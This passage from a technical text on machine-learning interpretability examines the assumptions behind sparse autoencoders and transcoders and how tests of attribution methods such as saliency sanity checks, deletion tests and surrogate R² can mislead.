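The penalty has the same form as the lasso's, but it makes the code for internal activations sparse rather than the list of input features. A typical dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 directions, 32 times the number of activations. Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, often with help from another language model.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that the choice of g contains an assumption about how a network arranges its concepts. They describe g as a projection, which replaces the scores v with the closest point in some allowed set S:

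g(v) = the point π in S that minimizes ‖π − v‖²

For the ReLU function, S contains every list of numbers with no negative entries. For TopK, each list in S must also have at most k entries above zero. JumpReLU, which sets scores below a threshold θ to zero, combines two projections.

| Encoder | Scores (2, 0.5, −1) become | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2, 0.5, 0) | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
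| JumpReLU, θ = 1 | (2, 0, 0) | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK, k = 1 | (2, 0, 0) | Concepts lie at different angles and all need the same number of latents |

### A disc inside a ring

A ReLU latent has a flat boundary because it is active wherever w·x + b is above zero, which in two dimensions is one side of a straight line. Suppose one concept fills a disc of radius 1 and another lies on a thin ring of radius 2 around it. Any half-plane that covers the disc also covers at least two thirds of the ring. The inputs that activate a latent covering the whole disc would therefore be a mixture of both concepts, even though the two never overlap.

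Several latents together can isolate the disc. Four half-planes can form a square that contains the disc and stays inside the ring, so all four latents are active together on the disc but nowhere on the ring. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves the general rule for ReLU encoders, which uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains a set of points. For closed sets like these, one latent can isolate a concept only if the concept's convex hull doesn't meet the convex hull of all other points. A group of latents that must all be active can isolate the concept if the concept's convex hull contains none of those other points.

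The disc meets the second condition but the ring doesn't, because the ring's convex hull includes the disc. Picking out the ring requires looking for inputs that activate at least one of several latents, so the blind spot comes partly from reading latents one at a time. In a test with two-dimensional clusters, Zhang and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well latents matched a surrounded concept. The score is 1 if the latents are active on the whole concept and nowhere else. The best single ReLU latent scored 0.405, and a combination of seven scored 0.887.

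TopK has a different weakness when the encoder has no biases. Doubling an activation vector then doubles every latent's score and leaves their order unchanged. Which latents are active therefore depends only on the vector's angle, and the disc and the ring cover the same angles. Biases can solve this. For example, with k = 1, a latent whose score is always 1.5 can have the highest score on the disc, while on the ring one of eight latents that point outwards in evenly spaced directions scores higher. Training may not find such a solution.

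### Matching the autoencoder to the concepts

Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on data where they knew the concepts. On two-dimensional clusters, ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate, but at most 0.5 for one that no straight line could. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both.

A second test used five clusters that spread out in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK uses k latents for every input, and its error for a cluster fell below 20 percent of the cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. With k = 8, it described the 6-dimensional cluster well and the other four badly. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters.

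To avoid both weaknesses, they designed an autoencoder called SpaDE, which replaces the linear scores with distances. Each latent has a prototype wⱼ, a point in activation space, and

z = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − wⱼ‖²)

Sparsemax replaces the scores with the closest list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Scores of −0.2, −0.4 and −2 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so an input close to two prototypes activates both, while a distant prototype stays off. The number of active latents can vary between inputs. When λ = 1 and there is one prototype at the center of the disc and eight spaced evenly around the ring, the central latent is active everywhere on the disc and nowhere on the ring.

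SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 for both kinds of cluster in the two-dimensional test. On the activations of DINOv2, another image network, its best latents matched 4 of 10 image classes perfectly, including gas pumps and French horns. But a distance-based method should work best on clustered data, and Hindupur and colleagues tested only concepts that exclude one another. "Canada", for example, is a country, a noun and a word that starts with C, and it isn't clear that prototypes suit such combinations. SpaDE also split one of the clusters in two. Hindupur and colleagues present it as an example of fitting an autoencoder to known geometry, and they don't expect any one design to be best everywhere.

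The geometry of real concepts is mostly unknown, though there are some clues. Hindupur and colleagues cite work showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can describe. Zhang and colleagues looked for latents in Gemma-2-2B that represent a token's first letter, but only 5 percent of the regions they found closely matched the letter. The region for "b" also contained "getBean" and "listBox", so the learned concept was closer to "b near the start" than to "starts with b".

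### When the code is too sparse

An SAE's sparsity level, L0, is the average number of active latents per token. Researchers have usually treated the choice of L0 as a trade-off in which more active latents improve reconstruction and fewer make the code easier to read. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that setting L0 too low also changes the concepts the SAE learns.

Suppose concept A is present in every input and concept B in half of them, each with strength 1 and in perpendicular directions. An SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. The correct dictionary, with latents A and B, gives a squared error of 1 on every input that contains B. A dictionary with latents A and A + B gives no error on any input. Training therefore favors the wrong dictionary, which mixes the two concepts because they occur together.

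In a larger simulation with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average, an SAE limited to 5 active latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. A researcher who chose between them by reconstruction error would reject the correct dictionary. When two concepts tend not to occur together, the SAE mixes them with opposite signs, so a latent for French poetry might have part of the Harry Potter direction subtracted from it. Raising the limit later in training did not fully undo the mixing, but starting with too high a limit and lowering it worked.

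They propose the average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary directions as a warning sign, because it rises when latents have the same concepts mixed into them. In the simulation, it was lowest at the correct L0. In 2025 tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and the latents were most useful for classifying texts at around that same L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. However, the measure was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values in one of the models, and at an L0 of 750 some latents in Gemma seemed to be active too often and others too rarely. There may be no single correct L0 for real activations.

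### Independence from the preceding text

The right level may also change as a text goes on. An SAE processes each token separately, and its training loss is a sum over tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, translate this sum into a statement about probabilities. If R(zₜ) is the sparsity penalty for token t, minimizing the loss amounts to finding the most probable codes when, before looking at the activations, one assumes

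P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) · … · exp(−λR(z_T))

The terms are multiplied, so the codes for different tokens are assumed to be independent, and every token is assumed to have the same expected sparsity. Neither assumption fits language. In two language models, Lubana and colleagues found that activations varied in more dimensions later in a text, and that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 percent of the variance in the next token's activation.

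Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to standard sparse autoencoders (SAEs), splits each token's activations into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a sparse part that is new. On web text, it and the best standard SAE each explained 79 percent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, but their codes differed greatly. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 against the slowly changing component of the activations, while standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable codes were similar within an event and different between events. Standard SAEs mostly grouped tokens by the word they contained.

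Some of this smoothness is built in, because the predictable part is a weighted average over earlier tokens. Neighboring tokens have nearly the same past, so their codes would tend to be similar even without any events. A test on sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, is less open to this objection. The predictable codes grouped the words by the correct reading, while standard SAE codes grouped them by the misleading one. An independence assumption in the loss also doesn't force the codes to be independent, since strong enough patterns in the activations can override it. Lubana and colleagues point out that the new method still assumes that the new part of each token is independent of the others.

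Researchers who use a single SAE for a model that places images and text in one space make a similar assumption, that a concept such as "sky" has the same direction in a photograph as in a caption. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) trained separate SAEs on images and text and compared the directions for 65 kinds of object. The average cosine was 0.49, an angle of about 61 degrees. Pairs of SAEs trained on the same kind of data agreed better, so variation between training runs can't account for the whole difference. A shared SAE needs two latents for the concept to reconstruct both directions, and forcing it to use one makes the reconstruction worse.

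### Different runs and random networks

If an SAE recovered the network's own concepts, training it again from a different random start should produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the latents of two SAEs as closely as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent were shared. In a smaller dictionary trained on the much smaller model Pythia 160M, 42 percent were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents had no match in any other run.

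The unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had very accurate descriptions, such as one for definite articles in legal language, so they weren't all noise. The disagreement between dictionaries resembles a Rashomon set, except that the network stays the same and the descriptions of it vary. Larger dictionaries agreed less, longer training increased agreement, and ReLU encoders agreed more than TopK encoders. Agreement doesn't make a dictionary correct, since a strong inductive bias can lead every run to the same wrong answer.

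In a simulation, the true concepts are known, so researchers can check directly whether an SAE recovers them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used simulated activations with 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 concepts, about 20 of them present at a time. When all concepts were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67 percent of the variance. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the concepts and the others 7 to 9 percent. The recovered concepts were nearly all common ones, because a rare concept contributes little to the average error.

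Interpretability scores are no better evidence of correctness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family and on copies with random weights, much as earlier researchers randomized image classifiers to test saliency maps. A language model described each latent, and the score measured how well it could use that description to pick out the tokens that activated the latent. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only when every occurrence of a token got a new random vector as its input.

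This control suggests that SAE latents from random networks are very easy to describe because they respond to individual words, which a random network still processes in a similar way each time. Heap and colleagues found that one or a few different tokens activated each latent at every depth in random networks, while in trained networks the number grew in later layers. The descriptions of the random networks' latents may well be accurate, but they are about the text, not anything the network has learned.

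Korznikov and colleagues applied the idea to the SAE itself, by fixing parts of it at random values and training the rest. On Gemma-2-2B, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When a few latents had to identify concepts such as sentiment, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. In one version, the directions were only partly random, because they could move during training as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This allows a turn of up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real concept. Even so, the small differences show that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that the learned directions are the right ones.

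### When sparsity favors a different mechanism

An ordinary SAE describes the activations at one point in a network. A transcoder has the same form but predicts a layer's output from its input, so it describes a step of the computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reported that transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, shows how a transcoder can still reproduce a layer's output by a different mechanism from the one the layer uses.

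The layer in the toy model returns the absolute value of each input separately, as ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ). A transcoder normally learns one latent for each of these ReLU terms. Olah then repeated one input, p, in the training data, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The correct mechanism needs three active latents for p, one per position. The transcoder instead learned an additional latent that activates on p and produces the whole output, because using one latent instead of three reduces the sparsity penalty.

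Suppose this latent adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs, and no other latent is active near p. At p it correctly returns 1 in all three positions. If x₁ drops to 0.9, the layer returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Someone tracing the computation through the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the first input affects the layer's second and third outputs. The error on the training data doesn't reveal this, because the layer and the transcoder give the same outputs there.

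To fix this, Olah proposes penalizing differences between the transcoder's slopes and the layer's, much like the gradient matching that connects several attribution methods. In the toy model, the penalty removed the false latent but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah calls the results very preliminary and doesn't expect matching the slopes exactly to be desirable in real networks, where superposition blurs them.

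Sparsity can cause a similar problem across layers. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* describes a toy model that computes a logical function in several steps. Cross-layer transcoders, which can write to several later layers at once, replaced the steps with a sum of single-step shortcuts. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this replacement. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* uses this kind of transcoder to draw diagrams of how a language model produces an answer. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it shows may be artifacts of the tools.

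### Edits with an imperfect dictionary

Supporters of SAEs can reply that a dictionary can be useful without being the true one. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating it as a practical way to divide up activation space, though other divisions are possible. Olah makes a similar allowance for SAEs that describe only activations. If the latents are understandable and explain the activations, he considers them a valid description of what the activations contain, even if they make the computation hard to follow.

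The best argument for this view comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes a latent, puts the altered activations back into the network and observes the output. This tests the network itself, just as running a credit model on a changed application tests the model. If the output changes as intended, the effect is real, whichever dictionary suggested the edit.

Korznikov and colleagues provide evidence that precise edits don't require a correct dictionary. They tested whether latents could be used to change one fact about a city without disturbing others. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the restricted ones scored 0.73. One possible reason is that 73,728 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions can be combined to approximate almost any change. A successful edit therefore shows that the change in activations influences what the network outputs about the fact, but it doesn't show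 that the dictionary is correct or that the network stores the fact in those latents.

Edits can also fail in ways that a better dictionary would avoid. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that strengthening a latent that mixes several concepts strengthens all of them, and may produce a combination that never occurs, such as a token that is at once a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. The network's response to such activations is hard to interpret. They suspect that this partly explains why steering language models with SAEs has often been disappointing. Anyone who uses an edit therefore has to measure both its intended effect and its side effects on the kinds of text it is meant for. An edit can be tested this way even if the latent is misnamed, but a safety auditor who wants to infer from an inactive "deception" latent that a model is being honest needs the name to be accurate.

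## Testing whether an explanation method fits a model

A test of an explanation method also rests on assumptions. In Han and colleagues' experiment, for example, explainers scored best when the test perturbed features the same way the explainers did. A good score shows that an explainer fits a model only if the test's assumptions also suit that model.

### Networks with random weights

The random networks used as controls for sparse autoencoders follow an earlier idea from image classification, that an explanation of what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to test saliency maps, which are images showing the attribution an explainer gives to each pixel. The first test replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input,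 and compared the maps before and after. The second test compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them.

Maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which combines the outputs of the last convolutional layer, changed in both tests. But Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps even after every layer had random weights. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model.

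The network's architecture can make edges stand out in a gradient map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions around it gave positive results. In a uniform area, either all nine results are positive or none are, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge, only some are positive, so the edge stands out for almost any filter weights, trained or random.

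The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how the researchers measured similarity. After they had randomized many layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the absolute values of the attributions kept a similar ranking. With the signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. Multiplying by the input can cause this difference. Suppose 80 percent of an image's pixels are black (0) and the rest are white (1). Multiplying the image by two unrelated sets of random slopes gives two maps that are zero on the same black pixels, so their absolute values have a rank correlation of 0.98, while the correlation of their signed values is 0.

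### What a randomized network keeps

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can decide the test's outcome. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a map for a random network may highlight it too. They added rectangles and circles to the digit pictures, then trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the added shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps looked different from the map for a random network. They relied on example maps, but a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that the method ignores the model altogether.

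Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomization test ranks explainers differently from deletion tests. In each of 1,000 photographs, they used blurred patches to replace the 30 regions that each explainer ranked highest. On this test, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, all of which beat it on the randomization test.

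They trace part of the conflict to noise. Researchers often compare maps with a similarity index that contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is small, which counts as an excellent result. An explainer can therefore improve its score by adding noise to its maps.

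Explanations can also stay similar because of what the randomization leaves in place. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output whatever weights the upper layers have, so a faithful map has to leave it blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of activations is five times as strong as another of equal size, and random weights give the stronger group a positive total, the weaker group's total exceeds it only 6 percent of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its outputs stayed correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

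These arguments are convincing for partly randomized networks. They are weaker for the maps that stayed similar when Adebayo and colleagues randomized every layer, because no trained layers remained. Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's weights should affect its explanation. They conclude that researchers can use the test to check for an effect, but shouldn't use it to rank the explainers that pass.

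Later work has mostly kept the test but limited its role. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that averages out noise and another that replaces the similarity index with the increase in a map's complexity after full randomization. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections and uses the test only as a supplement. For one of its own methods, the maps from before and after randomizing a network's last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00, so that method can't help debug those layers.

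Passing the test proves little, because an explainer that used the network's weights only to seed a random number generator would pass perfectly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. The skip-connection example suggests that they are not even necessary unless the randomization changes what the network responds to.

### Models with a known explanation

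Researchers can also build a model or a dataset for which they know the right explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this with small neural networks and derives the correct attributions relative to a baseline. Defining correctness relative to a baseline favors some explainers. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), the Shapley values with a zero baseline are (3, 3). A benchmark that treated these values as correct would mark the gradient, (3, 2), as wrong, even though the gradient gives the model's exact slopes at that point.

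A fair benchmark also needs every explainer to explain the same output. The log-odds of a logistic regression are a plain sum over the features, but its probability contains interactions, so correct explanations of the two can differ. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares only methods that explain the same output. Scoring can also hide errors. The tabular benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (2026) takes the absolute value of each attribution and scales the results to sum to 1, so it can't detect an attribution with the wrong sign.

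If researchers plant the pattern in the data, a model first has to learn it. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores from the formula

850 + 2.5 · history − 15 · inquiries − 4 · delinquencies − 100 · utilization

with four independent features. Li then trained five kinds of model, all with low error, and computed their SHAP values. The correct values in the table match the average size of each feature's contribution. History, for example, is spread evenly between 0 and 50, so it is 12.5 away from its average on average, and 2.5 × 12.5 = 31.25.

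| Feature | Correct value | Random forest | Support vector machine | Simple neural network | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Utilization | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

In Li's comparison, no SHAP value is off by more than 14 percent, and inquiries have the highest value and history the second highest for every model. Only the order of the last two features varies, and their correct values are nearly equal. This is weak evidence for Li's conclusion that explanations diverge even for a simple linear pattern. The comparison also can't show whether an error comes from SHAP or from the model. If the recurrent network overestimates the effect of inquiries, a faithful explainer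 should give inquiries a higher value. *VARSHAP* (2025) separates the two sources of error by testing explainers both on trained networks and on programs that compute the planted function exactly.

If an explanation method recovers the structure planted in a test, that is evidence only that it works on models with a similar structure. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) compares its method with LIME and SHAP on XAI-Bench, a set of simulated datasets whose target is a linear function, a nonlinear additive function or a function with jumps. Interventional Shapley values are guaranteed to recover each feature's contribution to an additive function, so a high score on the additive datasets is no evidence of how well a method explains interactions.

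If a model's structure is unknown, researchers could plant a known interaction in the real data, retrain the same kind of model and check whether the explainer finds it. Missing the interaction would be a clear warning about the explainer. If the explainer does find it, it can detect interactions of this kind, but it may still have missed other things the original model uses.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

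A deletion test can be run without knowing the correct explanation. The tester replaces features one at a time, starting with the one the explainer ranked highest, and records the model's output. The faster the output falls, the better the score. An insertion test starts from an input with the features removed, such as a blurred image, and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking should make the output rise quickly.

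The value used to replace a deleted feature can determine which explanation method scores better. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂ and the input is (5, 3), so the output is 8, and the features have averages of 4.5 and 0. The table shows the output before any deletion and after each one.

| Order of deletion | Replacing with 0 | Replacing with the average |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 8, 3, 0 | 8, 7.5, 4.5 |
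| x₂, then x₁ | 8, 5, 0 | 8, 5, 4.5 |

An explainer with a baseline of zero gives the attributions (5, 3) and ranks x₁ first. An explainer with the average as its baseline gives (0.5, 3) and ranks x₂ first. Both describe this model exactly, but each scores better when the test uses the same baseline as it does. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the choice of replacement. They used blurred patches because these keep an image's colors and make the altered image look less unnatural.

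Redundant features also distort deletion scores. Suppose a model returns 1 when either of two words is present, and the input contains both. Deleting one word doesn't change the output, so every ranking, however accurate, scores poorly after the first deletion.

Deletion also creates inputs unlike any in the training data, so the output may fall because the image looks strange and not because an important feature is missing. The remove-and-retrain test tries to avoid this by training new classifiers on training images with the top-ranked pixels removed. If those pixels mattered, accuracy should drop sharply. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports such a drop for both explainers it tested.

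The retrained classifiers have seen damaged images in training, but they are different models from the one being explained. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and the original model uses only x₁. A model retrained without x₁ can use x₂ instead and lose no accuracy, so an attribution that correctly identifies x₁ fails the test. The test measures whether the deleted features carry information that is unavailable elsewhere in the data, so it is more useful for studying the data than for checking faithfulness to a particular model.

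### Measuring a surrogate's error

A surrogate allows a more direct test because it predicts the model's output. The tester draws new inputs from the stated neighbourhood, runs both functions on them and computes

R² = 1 − Σ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

where f is the model, g is the surrogate and f̄ is the model's average output on these inputs. An R² of 1 means perfect agreement, and an R² of 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting f̄.

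A surrogate has to be tested on new inputs because it partly adapts to chance patterns in the sample it was fitted to. Suppose it has 50 coefficients and is fitted to 100 samples, and the part of the model it can't express behaves like random noise. Its average squared error will be about half the variance of that noise on the original samples, but about twice the variance on new ones.

The inputs must also come from the right neighbourhood. The table uses the rippled model from earlier, x + 0.5·sin(20x), and two straight lines, each fitted to a different interval.

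| Surrogate | R² on new inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 | R² on new inputs between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of 7.5, fitted between −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.97 | −32 |
| Slope of 0.97, fitted between −1 and 1 | 0.23 | 0.72 |

Each line is most accurate on the interval where it was fitted, and the steep one is useless outside its interval. An R², like a slope, is therefore ambiguous unless the neighbourhood is reported with it.

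A low average error can hide a few large errors, so it helps to count them. If none of 3,000 new inputs has an error above a chosen limit, the tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 inputs in the neighbourhood have errors above it. If two features are nearly identical throughout the neighbourhood, even a perfect fit doesn't establish what the coefficients mean.

### When explainers agree or disagree

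Someone who can't run such tests may compare several explainers instead, but the explainers may conflict. Bove and colleagues call this the disagreement problem, citing 2022 work by Krishna and colleagues. Explainers may give different top features, rank the same features differently or assign them opposite signs. LIME and SHAP can disagree even when both are faithful, because they make different assumptions. In user studies that Bove and colleagues cite, such conflicts confused people and lowered their trust. Some people may choose the most popular explainer, and a lender could publish whichever explanation makes its decision look best.

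Agreement between explainers is reassuring only if they would make different mistakes. Suppose each of three explainers picks the wrong top feature in 20 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in only 0.8 percent of cases. If their errors all come from the same unrecognized interaction, all three are wrong in 20 percent. For sin(πx) at x = 1, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion agree on an attribution of 0 because all three miss the same peak.

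Disagreement between explanation methods can reveal that a model is nonlinear. With the same baseline, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and occlusion give identical attributions for any linear model. If their results differ by more than sampling error, the model can't be linear over the inputs they use. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), occlusion gives (6, 6) and the other two give (3, 3). This difference is a sign of the interaction between x₁ and x₂, which none of the methods shows on its own.

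Li proposes generating a set of explanations instead of relying on one. The argument starts from a theorem about distribution shift, a change in the mix of cases. Suppose an explanation implies a model whose average loss is within ε₀ of the loss of the true relationship, but exceeds it by at least δ on average in some group. Now let a share λ of all cases come from this group alone, while the rest come from the original population. The explanation's excess loss is then at least

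λδ − ε₀

For example, an explanation may be wrong only about self-employed applicants, who are 1 percent of all applicants. If its excess loss is 0.5 for them and 0 for everyone else, the overall excess is 0.005, which is hard to notice. With λ = 0.1, the self-employed share rises to about 11 percent, and the theorem guarantees an excess of at least 0.045.

The theorem is a good reason to check an explanation separately for small groups, but it isn't a reason to prefer a set of explanations to a single one. Li combines the set into one final explanation, and if that explanation is also wrong about some group, the theorem applies to it too.

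An explanation belongs to Li's set only if it is close to the true one and helps a model predict well. Since the true explanation is usually unknown, the proof that such a set exists assumes that a badly wrong explanation can't lead to near-optimal predictions. This assumption can fail when features are correlated. If one feature is an exact copy of another, an explanation based on the wrong one supports equally good predictions.

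Predictive success is also stronger evidence of data fidelity than of faithfulness. In a 2026 experiment with the simulated credit scores, Li gave the language model GPT-4o explanations of varying quality. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was 5.97 points without an explanation, 3.36 with one that contained 10 percent noise, and 0.81 with the correct one. The lower error shows that the correct explanation contains information about the scores, but it doesn't show which features any particular lender's model uses.

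### What people already believe

Another weakness of tests with people is that participants can succeed by relying on what they already believe. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) asked 123 online workers to predict which words in a passage a language model would choose as the answer to a question. One model usually answered correctly. The other followed an odd rule, choosing the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. Some participants saw the ten words with the highest attributions, and all participants saw the model's real answer after each question. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the model's answer.

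| | No explanation | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Model with the odd rule | 16% | 69% | 58% |

Without explanations, participants who faced the odd model gave the true answer 48 percent of the time, so they seem to have kept answering the question themselves. Both explainers helped, but Integrated Gradients helped more with the accurate model, while the gradient helped more with the odd model, which didn't behave as participants expected. Researchers testing only the accurate model would therefore have recommended Integrated Gradients.

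In a second experiment, people tried to pick the better of two models by looking at the words highlighted for each. When the worse model followed the odd rule, they were right 95 percent of the time with Integrated Gradients and 89 percent with the gradient, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the worse model was a plausible one whose accuracy score was about 20 points lower, they were right 85 percent of the time with the gradient but only 52 percent with Integrated Gradients, which is close to guessing. González and colleagues caution that Integrated Gradients may still be more faithful, and that experts might make better use of it. Their experiments measure how well non-experts can use an explanation, not whether it is correct.

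A related danger is that people accept an explanation because it matches their expectations. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinician who sees a map highlighting fat in a patient's liver and concludes that the model has learned to recognize fatty liver. The paper cites studies from 2022 and 2023 that found confirmation bias in people who used explanations of predictive models.

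To address this, they turn the expectation into a rule that a program can check, such as "if an image contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, at least 80 percent of the attribution falls on the crossing". The user then chooses a way to measure the distance between two explanations and picks a reference explanation that satisfies the rule. Semantic match consists of the median distance from the reference, which shows whether the explanations are consistent with each other, and an AUC, which shows how well this distance separates explanations that satisfy the rule from those that don't.

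Cinà and colleagues first tried this on data with a planted interaction, in which x₁ raises the outcome if x₃ is 1 and lowers it if x₃ is 0. They trained a random forest and tested the rule that x₁ gets a positive SHAP value whenever x₁ is negative and x₃ is 0. The AUC was 0.99, but the median distance was 0.20, partly because the distance included an irrelevant feature. Without that feature, the median distance fell to 0.09 and the AUC to 0.92, and they concluded that the explanations matched the rule.

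The AUC is weaker evidence than it looks, because an explanation's SHAP values determine both whether it satisfies the rule and how far it is from the reference. Explanations with a positive value for x₁ will tend to be close to a reference that also has one, even if the SHAP values misdescribe the forest.

A test with a planted bias is more convincing. Cinà and colleagues trained one language model only on passages whose first sentence contained the answer, and another on passages with answers spread throughout. The procedure could distinguish the two models, because the first sentence consistently received a large share of the attribution in the biased model, often about half, while its share varied much more in the other.

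Cinà and colleagues also applied semantic match to an image network that judged, with 91.5 percent accuracy, whether a red shape was big or small compared with the other shapes in the picture. Only the red shape and the largest and smallest shapes should matter, but together they usually received less than half of the attribution. The researchers say this proves that the network relies on spurious patterns. However, they acknowledge that semantic match is reliable only if the explainer is faithful, and they tried only SHAP. Moving the irrelevant shapes and rerunning the network would test their claim without SHAP.
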